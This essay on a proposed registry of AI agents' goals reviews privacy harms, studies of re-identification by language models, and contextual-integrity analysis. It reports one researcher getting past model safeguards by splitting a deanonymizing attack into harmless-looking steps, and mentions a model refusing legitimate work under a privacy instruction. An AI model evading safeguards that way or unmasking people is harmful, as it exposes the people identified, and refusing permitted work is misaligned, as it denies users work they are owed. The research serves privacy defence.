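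Personal goals involve other people much more often. A son whose agent is looking for a care home may have to mention his mother's dementia. A manager might ask an agent to check whether an employee's sick leave justifies dismissal. The entry would contain the employee's health problem and the threat to their job, possibly before the employee knew about the threat. Clara's job agent may need the name of a former boss who has agreed to give her a reference but hasn't agreed to appear in a government database.

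A searchable registry could also combine what different users entered about the same person into a profile, even if that person had never filed an entry. For example, a search for a man's name might return his wife's divorce plans, his mother's travel arrangements and his employer's staffing review.

Asking third parties for permission would sometimes harm the user. If the registry notified Peter that he appeared in an entry about a divorce lawyer, he would learn what Clara was trying to keep from him. Removing third parties' names does little if the user's name remains, because "my husband" identifies Peter to anyone who knows the entry is Clara's. Replacing Clara's name with a code would therefore give him some protection too, at least from strangers.

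Removing all mention of other people from the record would make some of them less safe. A safety monitor ought to catch a goal such as "Find out where my wife is staying", but it could miss the danger if the reference to the wife were removed. A category such as "locating a private individual" could alert the monitor without naming her, but only if the husband chose it over a harmless-sounding one such as "professional services".

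## Experiments on inferring identity and private traits from records

A goal registry could replace its users' names with codes and still hold their plans in their own words. Re-identification means working out which person an unnamed record describes. Nobody has tried it on a goal registry, because none exists, but evidence from interviews, forum posts, search histories, chat logs and web traffic suggests that removing names would do little to protect people with a public professional profile. A stranger would struggle to identify most other people from one short entry, but a long series of entries would make it much easier.

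### Before language models

In 2006 AOL published its customers' search histories with numbers in place of names. Schneier's *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* reports that the release covered roughly 658,000 users over three months. New York Times reporters identified user No. 4417749 from her searches, which included one for landscapers in the town of Lilburn. AOL withdrew the data and called the release a mistake, but copies had already spread.

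In *Unique in the shopping mall* (2015), de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues studied three months of credit card records for 1.1 million people. The place and time of four purchases were enough to single out 90% of them. Knowing the price as well raised the risk of being singled out by 22% on average, and making the data coarser gave little anonymity. To put a name to a record, an attacker must already know about the four purchases from another source, such as receipts. But a registry entry with counterparties, dates and a spending limit would contain the same kinds of detail.

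A reporter had to work patiently through AOL's logs, and the card records were already in columns, but language models can work through ordinary prose at scale. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive study of how well they infer personal attributes from text, and it found that the usual ways of anonymising text did not stop them. A later system called AutoProfiler extracted sensitive attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85 to 92% accuracy, according to *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026). Such inferences don't require a name, so they would also affect registry users whom nobody managed to re-identify.

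### Naming people from interviews and posts

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals, 125 of them scientists, about how they use AI, after redacting some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used one language model to find the scientists who mentioned published research and another to search the web for matching publications. The second model rated its confidence in each match, and Li checked the top-rated ones by hand. Some were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author, while a paper with several authors only narrows the possibilities to those people.

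Li got past the models' safeguards by splitting the attack into steps that each looked harmless. When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". People required by law to register their agents would not have given that consent.

Lermen and colleagues attacked the same interviews without splitting up the task. They also tested an agent on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. They chose users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so that they would know the right answers, and then removed the names, links and account handles.

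In a further experiment, researchers searched 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the person behind a LinkedIn profile. A language model summarised each account, and software converted the summaries into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have similar meanings. A model picked the likeliest match from the 100 closest accounts, and a stronger model checked the choice and gave it a confidence score. An attacker can discard answers below a certain score to increase precision (the share of answers that are right), but this reduces recall (the share of people correctly identified).

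Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, reanalyzed the AOL logs. They excluded histories in which users had searched for their own names, and selected 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. An agent with web access then tried to name each user, and the researchers accepted a name only if public evidence supported it.

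Nobody knows for certain who gave most of Anthropic's interviews, so researchers cannot calculate how many identifications an attack missed. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, therefore had a model write 822 synthetic interviews using public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum. They tested 15 model set-ups on these. They also attacked all 1,250 real interviews, counting a match only if the same name came up in at least three of four runs.

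| Experiment | People tested | Searched among | Correctly identified | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, scientists' interviews | 24 | Open web | 6 (25%) | 6 of 7 top-rated matches |
| Lermen and colleagues, scientists' interviews | 33 | Open web | 9 (27%) | 82% |
| Lermen and colleagues, Hacker News users | 338 | Open web | 226 (67%) | 90% |
| Lermen and colleagues, LinkedIn to Hacker News | 987 | 89,000 accounts | About 55% | 90% |
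| Ko and colleagues, AOL histories | 40 | Open web | 10 | Unknown |
| Wen and Li, synthetic interviews | 822 | Open web | 47–48% in the five best set-ups | 89–97% for confident answers in the six strongest |
| Wen and Li, real interviews | 1,250 | Open web | 43 (3.4%) | Unknown |

The results range from 3.4% to 67% mainly because the groups of people differ. The Hacker News users had published their own identities, and Lermen and colleagues warn that such people are probably easier to find than most. Ko and colleagues picked promising histories, so their result of 10 out of 40 doesn't apply to AOL's customers in general. The 3.4% comes from the group closest to an unselected one, although its members were professionals talking about their work, and the strict matching rule may have excluded some correct names.

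Occupation also made a large difference. Among the synthetic interviews, the average set-up confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. A professor's employer, subject and publications are all on public websites and together usually fit only one person, whereas many actors share the same credits.

Wrong identifications can also cause harm. When the search results included the right name but the model did not choose it, the model named a specific wrong person in 81.6% of cases. With a goal registry, that mistake would attribute one person's plans to another.

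### Hiding in a large registry

Hiding among more accounts gave users less protection than one might expect. When Lermen and colleagues increased the number of Hacker News accounts from 1,000 to 89,000, recall at 90% precision fell only from 68.3% to 55.2%. By a rough extrapolation, they estimate about 45% for a million accounts. For the full set of accounts at 99% precision, they report 45.1% recall in their main results but 33.0% in their test of different crowd sizes.

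The attacker's success also depends on whether the target is in the data at all. Lermen and colleagues express this as a formula:

Precision = πT ÷ (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the chance that a target has a record in the data. Among people with a record, T is the share the attacker matches correctly and M is the share the attacker matches to the wrong record. F is the share of people without a record whom the attacker matches to one.

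An attack with T = 40%, M = 2% and F = 2% (invented figures) has a precision of 0.40 ÷ 0.42, or 95%, if everyone the attacker looks for is in the registry (π = 1). If only one in 100 of them is, precision falls to 17%, and the attacker can't trust a match. A compulsory registry would therefore help an attacker by removing doubt about whether an agent's user has an entry. A voluntary one would leave some doubt, but that may not be enough to protect users. With a stricter confidence threshold, one of the attacks in the paper found 9% of the users who had a match, at 90% precision, even when only one target in 10,000 had one.

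### Why several goals identify a person better than one

Each further goal rules out most of the people who shared the earlier ones. Suppose that among 10 million users, one in 500 is looking for a divorce lawyer, one in 2,000 is comparing prices for egg freezing, and one in 5,000 wants a payroll job in another city. Then 20,000 people have the first goal. If the goals are independent, only about 10 people have the first two, and the expected number with all three is 0.002. Somebody who has all three, like Clara in the earlier example, is almost certainly the only one. The numbers would fall more slowly in practice because real goals are related. For example, people who divorce often move.

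Lermen and colleagues measured this effect with films. They took 9,781 Reddit users who had posted both in a large film forum and in smaller ones, and treated each user's two sets of posts as if they came from different people. They then tried to match the sets using only the films discussed, with estimated ratings and dates.

| Films mentioned in both sets | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
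|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

Half of the heaviest posters were identifiable from their taste in films, a weaker clue than a search for a fertility clinic. These posters may also have written in more detail, which would explain some of the increase in identifiability.

Blurring the details in a record doesn't necessarily prevent an agent from identifying the person. Ko and colleagues gave agents a few film ratings from one Netflix customer and asked them to find that customer among 1,000. They had changed about half of the ratings by one star and moved the dates by up to three weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5 found 79.2% of customers from two ratings and 99.0% from eight. An older method that specialists designed for this task found 56 to 60% from two ratings and almost as many as GPT-5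 from eight. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 did no better than the older method with two ratings, so the advantage depends on the model.

When a user's entries are linked, an attacker who identifies the user from an entry about a job search also learns about a divorce mentioned in another entry. Ko and colleagues make the same point about search histories, where identifying the user turns queries about illness, debt or family crises into an account of that person's life.

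### Linking prompts to the person who wrote them

Instructions to chatbots and coding agents are the closest thing to declared goals that researchers have tested on a large scale. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) used real prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, and SWE-Chat, a collection of developers' sessions with coding agents. The cleaned data contained about 172,500 conversations from 25,000 WildChat users and 4,000 from 146 SWE-Chat users. The median conversation contained 45 words of the user's text in WildChat and 58 in SWE-Chat.

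The researchers imagined a provider whose customers switch to an anonymous service. The provider has their old conversations with names attached and receives the new ones without names. To link them, it converts each conversation into an embedding and finds the old conversation closest to each new one. An official who had last year's named registry entries and this year's coded ones could do the same.

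At the chosen threshold, the attack correctly linked at least one conversation for 50 to 75% of the SWE-Chat users with a known history, and for about 10% of such WildChat users. Random guessing stayed below 5% for SWE-Chat and 1% for WildChat. At the same threshold, the attack also wrongly linked 10% of the users with no known history. If a service had equal numbers of known and unknown users, the WildChat attack would therefore wrongly link about as many unknown users as it correctly linked known ones. The SWE-Chat result is stronger but involves only about 30 known users. Those users had more conversations each than the WildChat users, and developers probably return to the same projects, which would make their prompts easier to recognise.

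A registry might give each entry a new code so that a user's goals can't be linked. Pham and colleagues tested whether an attacker could regroup conversations by author without knowing any names. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when each group mixes fewer authors and contains more of each author's writing. The best methods scored about 0.45 to 0.6 on SWE-Chat and 0.4 to 0.5 on WildChat, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for simple baselines. New codes would make regrouping imperfect, but an attacker would still link some users' entries.

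Everyday chats seem harder to link to a real name than to an earlier conversation. Ko and colleagues chose 30 revealing conversations from 1,916 ChatGPT sessions, masked the names, email addresses and file paths, and gave them to an agent with web access. The agent identified one person. The logs came from at most 12 people whom the researchers knew, so they could confirm the name, but the test was too small to establish a success rate.

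### What an identification costs

Each of Li's attempts cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 for each profile they gave to their agent. The agent correctly identified the people behind 226 of 338 Hacker News profiles, so each correct identification cost between $1.50 and $6. They estimate that a human investigator could need hours for the same work.

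At a few dollars per person, an attacker can try to identify everyone in a dataset, whereas an investigator who needs hours per person has to choose a target first. Suppose someone steals a registry of a million unnamed users and spends $2 on each. If the 3.4% rate for Anthropic's interviews held, the thief would spend $2 million and identify 34,000 people, at about $59 each. A blackmailer could spend far less by first selecting the entries about affairs or debts. Attackers could also use the models' confidence ratings to decide which names to trust. In Wen and Li's six strongest set-ups, keeping only the confident answers raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%.

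Models are also quickly getting better at identifying people. With web search, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, named 42.0% of the people in a sample of 143 synthetic interviews, and GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, named 95.1% at its highest reasoning setting. Both figures are high partly because the sample contains only interviews that at least one set-up had already solved. Two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider's safeguards, were among the five best on the full set. Three open-weight models named 15 to 28% of the people without searching the web.

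A registry that looks anonymous when it leaks may therefore not stay anonymous. The AOL logs were nearly 20 years old when Ko and colleagues linked ten of them to named people. Plans can also become easier to trace once they succeed. Li expects more of the scientists to become identifiable as they publish the work they described, and people who find a new job usually add the employer to their LinkedIn profile.

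### Recovering a goal from web traffic

Web traffic can reveal a hidden goal, as Clara's list of fertility clinics did. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) tested this with agents that run on the user's own computer and research a question online. An internet provider can't read the encrypted pages, but it can often see which sites the agent visits, when, and how much data it transfers. The agents visited 70 to 140 sites per question, far more than a person normally would in the same time.

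The researchers gave a language model five example questions, each with its list of visited sites, then asked it to reconstruct new questions from the sites alone. Another model scored the reconstructions from 0 to 1. On one set of 20 questions, they scored 0.77 for having the same purpose as the original and 0.74 for needing the same type of source, but only 0.52 for having the same subject. The attacker would often learn that a user was comparing medical treatments, for example, without learning which ones. Other agents visited fewer sites and revealed less about the questions.

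Over several sessions, the attack recovered up to 19 of 32 personal traits with high accuracy. The users were invented profiles, and a language model wrote their questions to reflect selected traits, so real people's traffic may be less revealing. The attack also assumes that the user has no VPN and that the site names are visible. *PersonaFingerprint* (2026) reports that encrypted traffic can reveal something about a person's browsing habits even when different people visit the same sites. AI agents generated the browsing in this study too.

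These results also mean that some users' goals are already exposed to their internet provider, whether or not a registry exists. The exposure is smaller for agents that run on remote servers, because their visits to websites don't pass through the user's own connection.

### Removing or rewriting the revealing details

Wen and Li tested several defences against 12 attack set-ups on their sample of 143 interviews. An attacker can choose the model that works best, so the last column matters more than the average.

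| Defence | Average share of people named | Share named by the best attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Masking names, places and similar terms | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Deleting passages that a trained model marks as risky | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| Instructing the attacker's model not to identify anyone | 21.6% | 58.0% |

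Masking changed only 0.42% of the characters. It removed names but left combinations of details, such as a job, a project and a period of years, that can identify someone. False details worked better, although some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and kept their original guess. A safety registry could hardly allow false details, because they would make the declared goals inaccurate.

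Pham and colleagues found that rewriting prompts did little to stop an attacker from linking them. They tried making every prompt formal, replacing identifying details with placeholders, and adding text designed to mislead the embedding software. Changing a prompt's style doesn't change its topic, and an attacker can fail on most of a user's conversations and still succeed on one. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) similarly concludes that removing sensitive words doesn't stop a motivated adversary.

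More thorough anonymisation protects people better but makes the text less useful. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) compares five levels of anonymisation and finds that attackers' accuracy and the text's usefulness both decline as the level rises, with the best compromise in the middle. According to *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026), anonymised inputs generally made models perform worse, and the more capable models lost the most. The decline was severe on a test of retrieving specific facts, but most models improved on a test of truthfulness. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) finds that the value of a sensitive detail depends on what the user wants. For instance, a town's name matters in a search for a local lawyer but not in a question about divorce law.

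All three experiments measured how useful the rewritten text was for ordinary language tasks. None tested whether a safety monitor, which needs different details, could still recognise a dangerous goal in that text. For example, the distinctive part of an order for laboratory supplies could identify the scientist and also be the only sign of danger.

Another option is to leave the text unchanged and instruct the monitor's model not to identify anyone. Such an instruction would probably be necessary, because models can identify people by accident. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables, one without names, and asked ordinary business questions about them. Claude 4.5 linked the one person who appeared in both tables in 77% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 13%. A privacy instruction cut these rates to 7% for Claude and zero for GPT-5, but task completion also fell, from 97% to 92% for Claude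 and from 87% to 77% for GPT-5. When the user asked for a named target, the instruction still stopped nearly all identifications, but Claude's task completion dropped from 99% to 45% because it refused legitimate work too.

An instruction like this doesn't stop a thief from using a different model, and it may only hide what the monitor has found. In 37% of the answers where Wen and Li's models withheld a name, a search had already found the correct one. Those names would remain in the monitor's search records, where someone else could read them.

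### How close these records are to a registry

A single registry entry would probably identify a person less often than an interview did. A declared goal might have ten words, while each synthetic interview contains about 800 words of answers, beginning with a description of the person's job, and each profile in the Hacker News experiments summarises many posts. Much of what people ask a personal agent to do also leaves no public trace, so a web search for a stranger's plan to leave a marriage may find nothing.

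Search logs are a better guide to what a registry would contain after a few months, because both record a series of things one person wants. Registry entries would be fewer but easier to interpret, because users would state each purpose, which in search logs has to be guessed from keywords. Prompts to coding agents are closest in form, but they come from a small group of developers and mostly concern software. Card records and browsing traces can stand in for structured fields such as payments and counterparties, but researchers have tested them separately from the text. Nobody has measured what an attacker could do with all these kinds of data together, or how well broad categories would protect users when the attacker also has the dates.

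Most of these experiments also involve strangers searching the web or a company searching its own files. None tested an attacker like Clara's husband, who has private knowledge and needs to recognise only one person. Such attackers may be the people most interested in a personal agent's goals.

A provider could run much of the missing test on its own logs, with its users' consent. It would reduce their instructions to one-line goals, remove the names, and measure how many people an attacker could identify from one entry, ten entries and a year of entries. Running a safety screen on the same entries would show how much detail the monitor needs.

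## Whether disclosure breaks the norms of the setting

A registry could protect every entry from thieves and still pass Clara's plans to people she never meant to tell. If the law let those people read her entries, this wouldn't be a leak, but she might still feel that her privacy had been invaded. Under the theory of contextual integrity, her complaint is justified if sharing the information broke the norms of the setting it came from. Diamantis criticizes the theory in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* but acknowledges that it has become a dominant academic theory of privacy. Of 151 recent legal works that mention it, Diamantis found only ten that discuss it critically and choose another framework.

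### Five parameters and a presumption

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed the theory of contextual integrity to explain how watching people in public can violate a right to privacy. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argued that it can because each area of social life has its own norms for gathering and passing on information. On older accounts, someone walking down a street has no complaint against a camera, because any passer-by could see them too.

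The 2004 article treated norms about what people may ask or reveal separately from norms about who may hear it afterwards. Under the second kind of norm, a friend may hear about someone's sexual history but shouldn't repeat it. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, illustrates the first kind with an airline, which needs to know a passenger's destination but shouldn't ask whom they will meet there. A personal agent that plans the whole trip may know the flight, the hotel and the meeting, which people used to disclose to separate recipients.

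Nissenbaum's 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*, describes norms with five parameters, according to extracts on the website of Internet2, a networking consortium of American universities:

- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes, such as consent, confidentiality, purchase or legal compulsion

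Changing one or two of these can make an acceptable flow of information objectionable. For instance, as Bit by Bit's *6.6.3 Privacy* points out, many patients wouldn't mind if their doctor shared their records with another doctor, but would object if their doctor sold the records to a marketing company.

The transmission principle is the least familiar parameter. In *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*, Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024) looked for it in interviews with fitness tracker users by collecting every remark of the form "this is fine if". They found 11 conditions, including need, consent, anonymity and aggregation. One person was comfortable with a doctor knowing their fitness data but less comfortable with "it being in a file". The doctor and the data were the same in both cases, so the difference was the record, which a registry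 always creates.

Nissenbaum calls a new practice that departs from an established norm a prima facie violation, meaning that it counts as a violation unless someone can justify it. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defends this presumption because established norms represent a settled compromise between many interests. Supporters of the new practice can overcome the presumption by showing that the practice is morally better, considering the interests of everyone affected, general values such as freedom and fairness, and the purposes of the setting. In healthcare, for example, patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away, which can endanger their own health and other people's. Confidentiality therefore serves the purpose of healthcare as well as the patient's interest in secrecy.

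Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, turned part of the theory into formal logic. Positive norms (P) allow a transmission under some condition, and negative norms (N) forbid it unless a condition holds. A transmission complies if it satisfies at least one positive norm and every negative norm:

Complies = (P₁ or P₂ or …) and N₁ and N₂ and …

For example, P₁ might let a provider send Clara's request to a clinic if she asked it to, and N₁ might let health information reach the state only under a court order. A routine upload to a registry would then violate N₁. Conditions can also refer to past and future actions, so a norm could require the recipient to delete the request later. Barth and colleagues report that the logic can express many of the privacy rules in American laws on health, children's data and finance. Software could therefore check a registry's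 disclosures against written norms, but people would still have to decide which norms to write.

### Clara's search, step by step

The procedure in Nissenbaum's book has nine steps. The first five describe the new practice, and the last four evaluate it. Suppose Clara tells her agent, "Find me a fertility clinic in Utrecht," and the law requires her provider to file every instruction, with the user's name, in a registry run by a safety agency. The evaluator first describes this as a series of information flows. Clara is the subject of each flow, except any in which a researcher receives only totals.

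| Flow | Sender and recipient | Type of information | Transmission principle | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to agent | Clara to her provider | A request for help | Voluntary, so that the agent can do the task | Starting point |
| Agent to registry | Provider to safety agency | A dated record of a plan | Compulsory | Sender, recipient, type and principle |
| Registry to police | Agency to police | A lead or evidence | Under a warrant, or on request | Sender, recipient, type and principle |
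| Registry to insurer | Agency to insurer | A sign of future medical costs | Sale or data-sharing agreement | Sender, recipient, type and principle |
| Registry to researcher | Agency to researcher | An unnamed entry or a total | Approval of the study, with names removed | Sender, recipient, type and principle; with totals, also the subject |

The wording of Clara's request may reach the police unchanged, but its meaning changes with each recipient. If the agent ran entirely on her own computer, no provider would receive the request, and the registry would be the first organisation to learn of her plan.

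Next the evaluator identifies the setting, which Nissenbaum defines by its purposes, roles and activities. People use the same agent in many settings, so the evaluator has to identify the setting from the task. Clara's search belongs to healthcare, whereas the same agent's search for shoes would belong to shopping. Family life is also relevant if her request mentions Peter.

The table covers the third and fourth steps, the people involved and the transmission principles. In the fifth step, the evaluator compares the flows with established norms. People seeking treatment usually choose whom to tell, tell those who can help, and expect confidentiality. The registry departs from all of these norms. The safety agency has no part in Clara's care, she can't refuse to tell it, and it learns of her plan before any doctor does. The registry is therefore a prima facie violation at the sixth step.

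The seventh step is to weigh harms, freedom and power. Clara could suffer if Peter or her employer learned of the search, and officials would know a great deal about her while she knew almost nothing about them. Disclosure could help officials catch a dangerous agent, but the chance of that is tiny for a clinic search. The most likely dangers, such as an agent that steers patients to a fraudulent clinic or copies their medical files, wouldn't show up in Clara's instruction.

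At the eighth step, the evaluator considers the purposes of healthcare. Clara might postpone her search or enter something like "personal errands", which would also make the registry less accurate. Surveys and experiments would be needed to estimate how many people would react this way. The registry would also have to benefit healthcare to compensate, and it isn't obvious that a general gain in AI safety would do so.

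The ninth step is to make a recommendation, which here should be against the named entry but not necessarily against every kind of disclosure. Nissenbaum points out that regulators can adjust each parameter separately, so a law could exempt health tasks, limit who may read the entries, or let the agency receive only totals.

Disclosure to each later recipient has to be judged separately. Giving a researcher yearly totals of clinic searches in each province could serve healthcare by showing where patients lack treatment, provided that the totals don't expose anyone. Disclosure to the insurer is much harder to defend, because it would normally learn of treatment from a claim but could learn from the registry about treatment that Clara was only considering.

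Whether police access breaks the norms depends mostly on the transmission principle. Chan and colleagues suggest releasing identifiable records about specific users only after investigators show a compelling need, a third party approves, or both. Police who already suspected Clara could ask her provider for her records under a warrant. The registry would also let them search for everyone looking for a fertility clinic, without suspecting any of them. In a country that denies fertility treatment to single women, the search results would give police a list of possible offenders.

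The five parameters may miss one kind of misuse. Suppose the safety agency keeps Clara's entry but begins using it to look for benefit fraud. The subject, sender, recipient and type of information all stay the same, so unless the transmission principle limited the purpose, the evaluator would find no new flow. Nissenbaum says a colleague, Anupam Datta, has urged her to add "use" as a further parameter, and that she is increasingly persuaded. Her own concern is companies that obtain data by buying the firm that holds it. A goal registry would be a strong case for adding "use", because a single agency can repurpose data without passing it on.

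A reader can also combine pieces of information that were each acceptable to share into something that nobody agreed to share. Nissenbaum retells a story in which a priest at a party mentions that his first penitent confessed to murder, and another guest then reveals that he was that penitent. Clara's clinic and lawyer entries can be combined in the same way. Clinic norms cover the first entry and legal norms cover the second, but the inference that she is leaving Peter needs a separate judgement.

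### Professional secrets and their exceptions

People have long had to confide in others to get things done, and several professions have rules about when a confidant may break that trust. The examples below are American, except for the English banking case.

| Confidant | What the client reveals | When danger or law overrides confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Symptoms and medical history | Federal health privacy rules let a doctor alert someone who can prevent a serious and imminent threat. Under California's *Tarasoff* ruling of 1976, a therapist must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim. |
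| Lawyer | Past conduct, plans and legal strategy | The American Bar Association's model rules let a lawyer disclose what is necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. |
| Bank | Income, debts and payments | In *Tournier* (1924), the Court of Appeal recognised exceptions for legal compulsion and public duty. American banks must also file suspicious activity reports and report cash transactions above $10,000. |
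| Librarian | Reading and research interests | The American Library Association's code of ethics contains no exception for danger. State laws commonly allow disclosure under a court order. |

Doctors and lawyers first learn of a specific danger and then tell someone who can act on it. They don't send the state a list of all their clients' intentions so that officials can look for the dangerous ones. A registry would reverse that order by requiring disclosure before any suspicion.

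Bank reporting comes closest to a goal registry. Banks report to a government body under standing rules, and they report large cash transactions even when they suspect nothing. But they report particular transactions, most of which have already happened, while a goal registry would hold plans that the user might abandon. Anyone who favours the banking model also has to consider how far its records have spread beyond those who first used them.

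A provider could follow the doctors' rule without a registry by screening instructions itself and contacting the police only if it found a serious and imminent threat. The man in the earlier example whose agent was looking for his wife might lead it to contact the police, but Clara's search for a clinic would not. The provider would be a poorer judge than a doctor who had met the patient, and it would have far more users to judge. But its mistakes would expose only the people it flagged, not everyone, as a registry would.

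These duties of confidence also help the professionals do their work. A lawyer who doesn't know the damaging facts can't prepare a defence. An agent also needs candid instructions. If Clara had expected an official to read what she told her job-hunting agent, she might have left out Veldt's name, and her application might have gone to her own manager.

### Disease notification

Doctors in many countries must report certain infections to public health officials, often with the patient's name and without consent, and few people find this scandalous. According to Internet2's extracts, Nissenbaum classifies such reporting as a departure from confidentiality but accepts it because it supports the values of healthcare. Reporting helps officials find the source of an outbreak and stop others from catching the disease. She distinguishes this from simply trading the patient's interests for other people's.

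Disease notification has several features that a general goal registry would lack, though the registry's supporters could argue that dangerous agents resemble an infection, since one person's agent can harm many others and early warning helps. The law lists the diseases, and a doctor reports a case only after a diagnosis or a well-founded suspicion. The reports go to health officials who can provide treatment and trace contacts. They don't include healthy patients or most sick ones.

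A general registry would be more like requiring doctors to send in every patient's notes in case some mentioned cholera. As in the earlier calculation, nearly all the registry's alerts would be false.

A narrower scheme would match notification much better. Suppose a law listed a few dangerous tasks, such as ordering the genetic material of certain pathogens, and required providers to tell a biosecurity office about any agent that attempted one. The reports would contain a specific type of information and go to an office whose work concerns it. Legitimate scientists would also appear in the reports, but their laboratories already work under safety rules, and reporting such orders would fit the purposes of that setting.

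In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2025) mentions another case of sharing information for safety, in which travellers must show airport security officers the contents of their luggage on request. This applies even to people nobody suspects, so a search can be acceptable without suspicion. But the officer looks for dangerous objects and normally returns the bag without listing what was in it. Real-time monitoring of agents could similarly check for danger without recording everything it examines, whereas a registry would be more like keeping an inventory of every suitcase.

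### Which confidant an agent resembles

In handling Clara's request, the agent is most like a librarian, because it finds information about clinics and doesn't examine her or give a medical opinion. If she asked it to interpret her test results, it would be doing part of a doctor's work, and the agent that looks for a divorce lawyer may soon be summarising her legal position. An agent that pays the clinic handles the kind of information a bank does. A registry law based on any one profession's rule would therefore be too strict for some tasks and too loose for others.

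A human personal assistant is a closer match overall. Personal assistants have no professional code of secrecy, but under the common law they generally may not disclose an employer's confidential information for someone else's purposes. They may usually report that the employer is about to commit a crime, so the rule is again confidentiality with an exception for a specific danger.

The comparison with a personal assistant is weaker for the provider, because it runs the same service for millions of people and may have its own commercial uses for their instructions. A personal assistant who kept copies of every employer's letters and searched them for business ideas would break the norm even if no government required a registry. The flow of information from Clara to her provider therefore needs checking too, especially if the provider keeps her request after finding the clinic.

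### Objections to the theory

Personal agents are new, and norms about what their providers may pass on have barely formed. In *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider explain that a flow of information may conform to the norms, breach one, or fall into a "lacuna", where no relevant norm exists. A lacuna leads to the same kind of evaluation as a breach. Nissenbaum had already argued in 2019 that evaluators can judge an unprecedented practice without finding an older one to compare it with.

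The distinction still matters because the registry's supporters have to overcome a presumption against it only if it breaches a norm of healthcare. A government would therefore have a reason to describe its registry as unprecedented, so that no existing norm seems to apply. But people looked for clinics long before they had AI agents to help. Diamantis quotes Nissenbaum's view that a bank's customers can reasonably expect the same information rules online, by telephone and in a branch. By that reasoning, the norms of healthcare already cover Clara's request. A gap in the norms is more plausible for dangers that arise only when thousands of agents act at once, because no doctor or librarian has had to report such dangers.

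Other critics think the presumption gives too much weight to the status quo. Van de Poel (2022), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, argues that this conservatism may be a problem when a technology raises new kinds of moral issue, and that the theory may not reveal every morally relevant effect. Agents that can copy themselves and coordinate might raise such issues. Defenders can reply that the presumption can be overcome, as disease notification shows. It would delay a useful registry only until someone produced evidence of its usefulness, and the two break-ins discussed earlier provide little.

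The status quo can also be unjust. Established practices may simply be the ones that powerful people prefer, and Nissenbaum accepts that calling them a settled compromise may be naive. She hopes that careful analysis can show whether a convention is oppressive or fair. This only works if evaluators go on to the later steps, but Diamantis notes that computer scientists and lawyers who use the theory often stop once they have identified the norms.

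Diamantis considers gradual change a greater danger. A company can alter its data practices a little at a time, and each change becomes part of the norm by which people judge the next. A goal registry could grow in the same way. It might begin with laboratory agents, add agents that trade shares, then add all agents that spend money, and eventually give the police access. As Diamantis points out, Nissenbaum concedes in her book that the framework seems to offer no buffer against such shifts. She replies that well-established norms may be robust enough to stop them, but this provides no safeguard if they aren't. A legislature could add one by comparing every proposed extension with the norms that existed before the registry, rather than with the previous year's registry.

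The theory also doesn't settle who should describe the setting or weigh the values. Diamantis asks how a neutral judge would decide between a company and one of its users. Nissenbaum compares people using Google with researchers in a library, but Google might describe them as customers, and its advertisers might see an audience. Each description brings different norms. A judge who picked one would still have to balance freedom, security, efficiency and many other values, with no ranking among them. The side with more money and better lawyers would tend to win. Diamantis also cites Prégent's warning, in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology* (2025), that someone with bad intentions could steer the evaluation.

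Diamantis also points out that if a search engine is like a library, it could demand identification before every search. When he took his son to get a library card, he had to show his driving licence, and giving a false identity would have been a felony in Iowa. For agents, this argument supports something like Estonia's code. It gives weaker support to a goal registry, because the norms that let a library check borrowers' identities also require it to protect the records of what they read.

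Vulnerable people may lose out even without manipulation. Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte, as summarised by Diamantis, argue that an analysis based on norms can miss such people's special privacy needs. A majority with nothing to hide from a spouse might find it normal for household members to see one another's agent records, but Clara would not.

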